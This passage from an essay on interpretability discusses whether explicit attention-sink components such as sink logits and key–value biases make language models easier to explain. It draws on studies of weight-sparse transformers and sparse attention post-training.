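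Timkey and van Schijndel thought the better long-term solution was to build models that need no correction. That is reasonable if the redesign has no drawbacks. But researchers explaining an existing model can now make most of these corrections with modest effort, which weakens the case for redesigning models solely to avoid them.

### How much would it help?

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers give a sense of how much explainability can improve, and with what tradeoffs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

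To measure interpretability, they deleted as much of a model as they could while it still performed a simple task, then counted the remaining connections. Averaged over a set of hand-written tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, needed only nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models also have a clear meaning, far more than in ordinary models.

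Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. A key–value bias adds very few parameters and hardly changed the loss of small models. But it makes only one function explicit and leaves the rest of the model as hard to understand as before.

Gao and colleagues also came closest to testing whether an explicit component makes models easier to explain. They added a sink logit to each attention head in some of their models and found that it "leads to cleaner attention circuits" without much effect on the loss.

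One of their circuits shows how a sink logit can make a head easier to explain. The circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal for open brackets over the text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. A second head uses its sink logit to turn this estimate into a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the sink logit is 5 and the text has 100 tokens. If the tokens all score −2, together they get 8% of the attention, and the head adds almost nothing. If they all score 3, they get 93%. The threshold is set by the sink logit, which anyone can read from the model's parameters.

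This explanation also led to a correct prediction. Because the first head takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

The way Gao and colleagues measure circuits may favor an explicit sink. They delete a part by fixing it at its average over all tokens. If a normalized value is 55 at the first token and near zero at the other 255, its average is about 0.2, so deleting it would destroy the sink. Every circuit that relies on that sink would therefore have to include the parts that create it, whereas a sink logit stays in place whatever else they delete.

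*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. In GPT-2, this reduced attention to the BOS token to about zero from layer 5 onwards. After the training, far fewer heads were needed to explain most of the model's behavior on a copying task. But the training changed attention to every token, so the smaller circuits may have had little to do with the loss of the attention sink.

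No published study appears to have trained ordinary language models with and without a bias or gate, applied the same interpretability tools to both, and compared how easy they are to explain.
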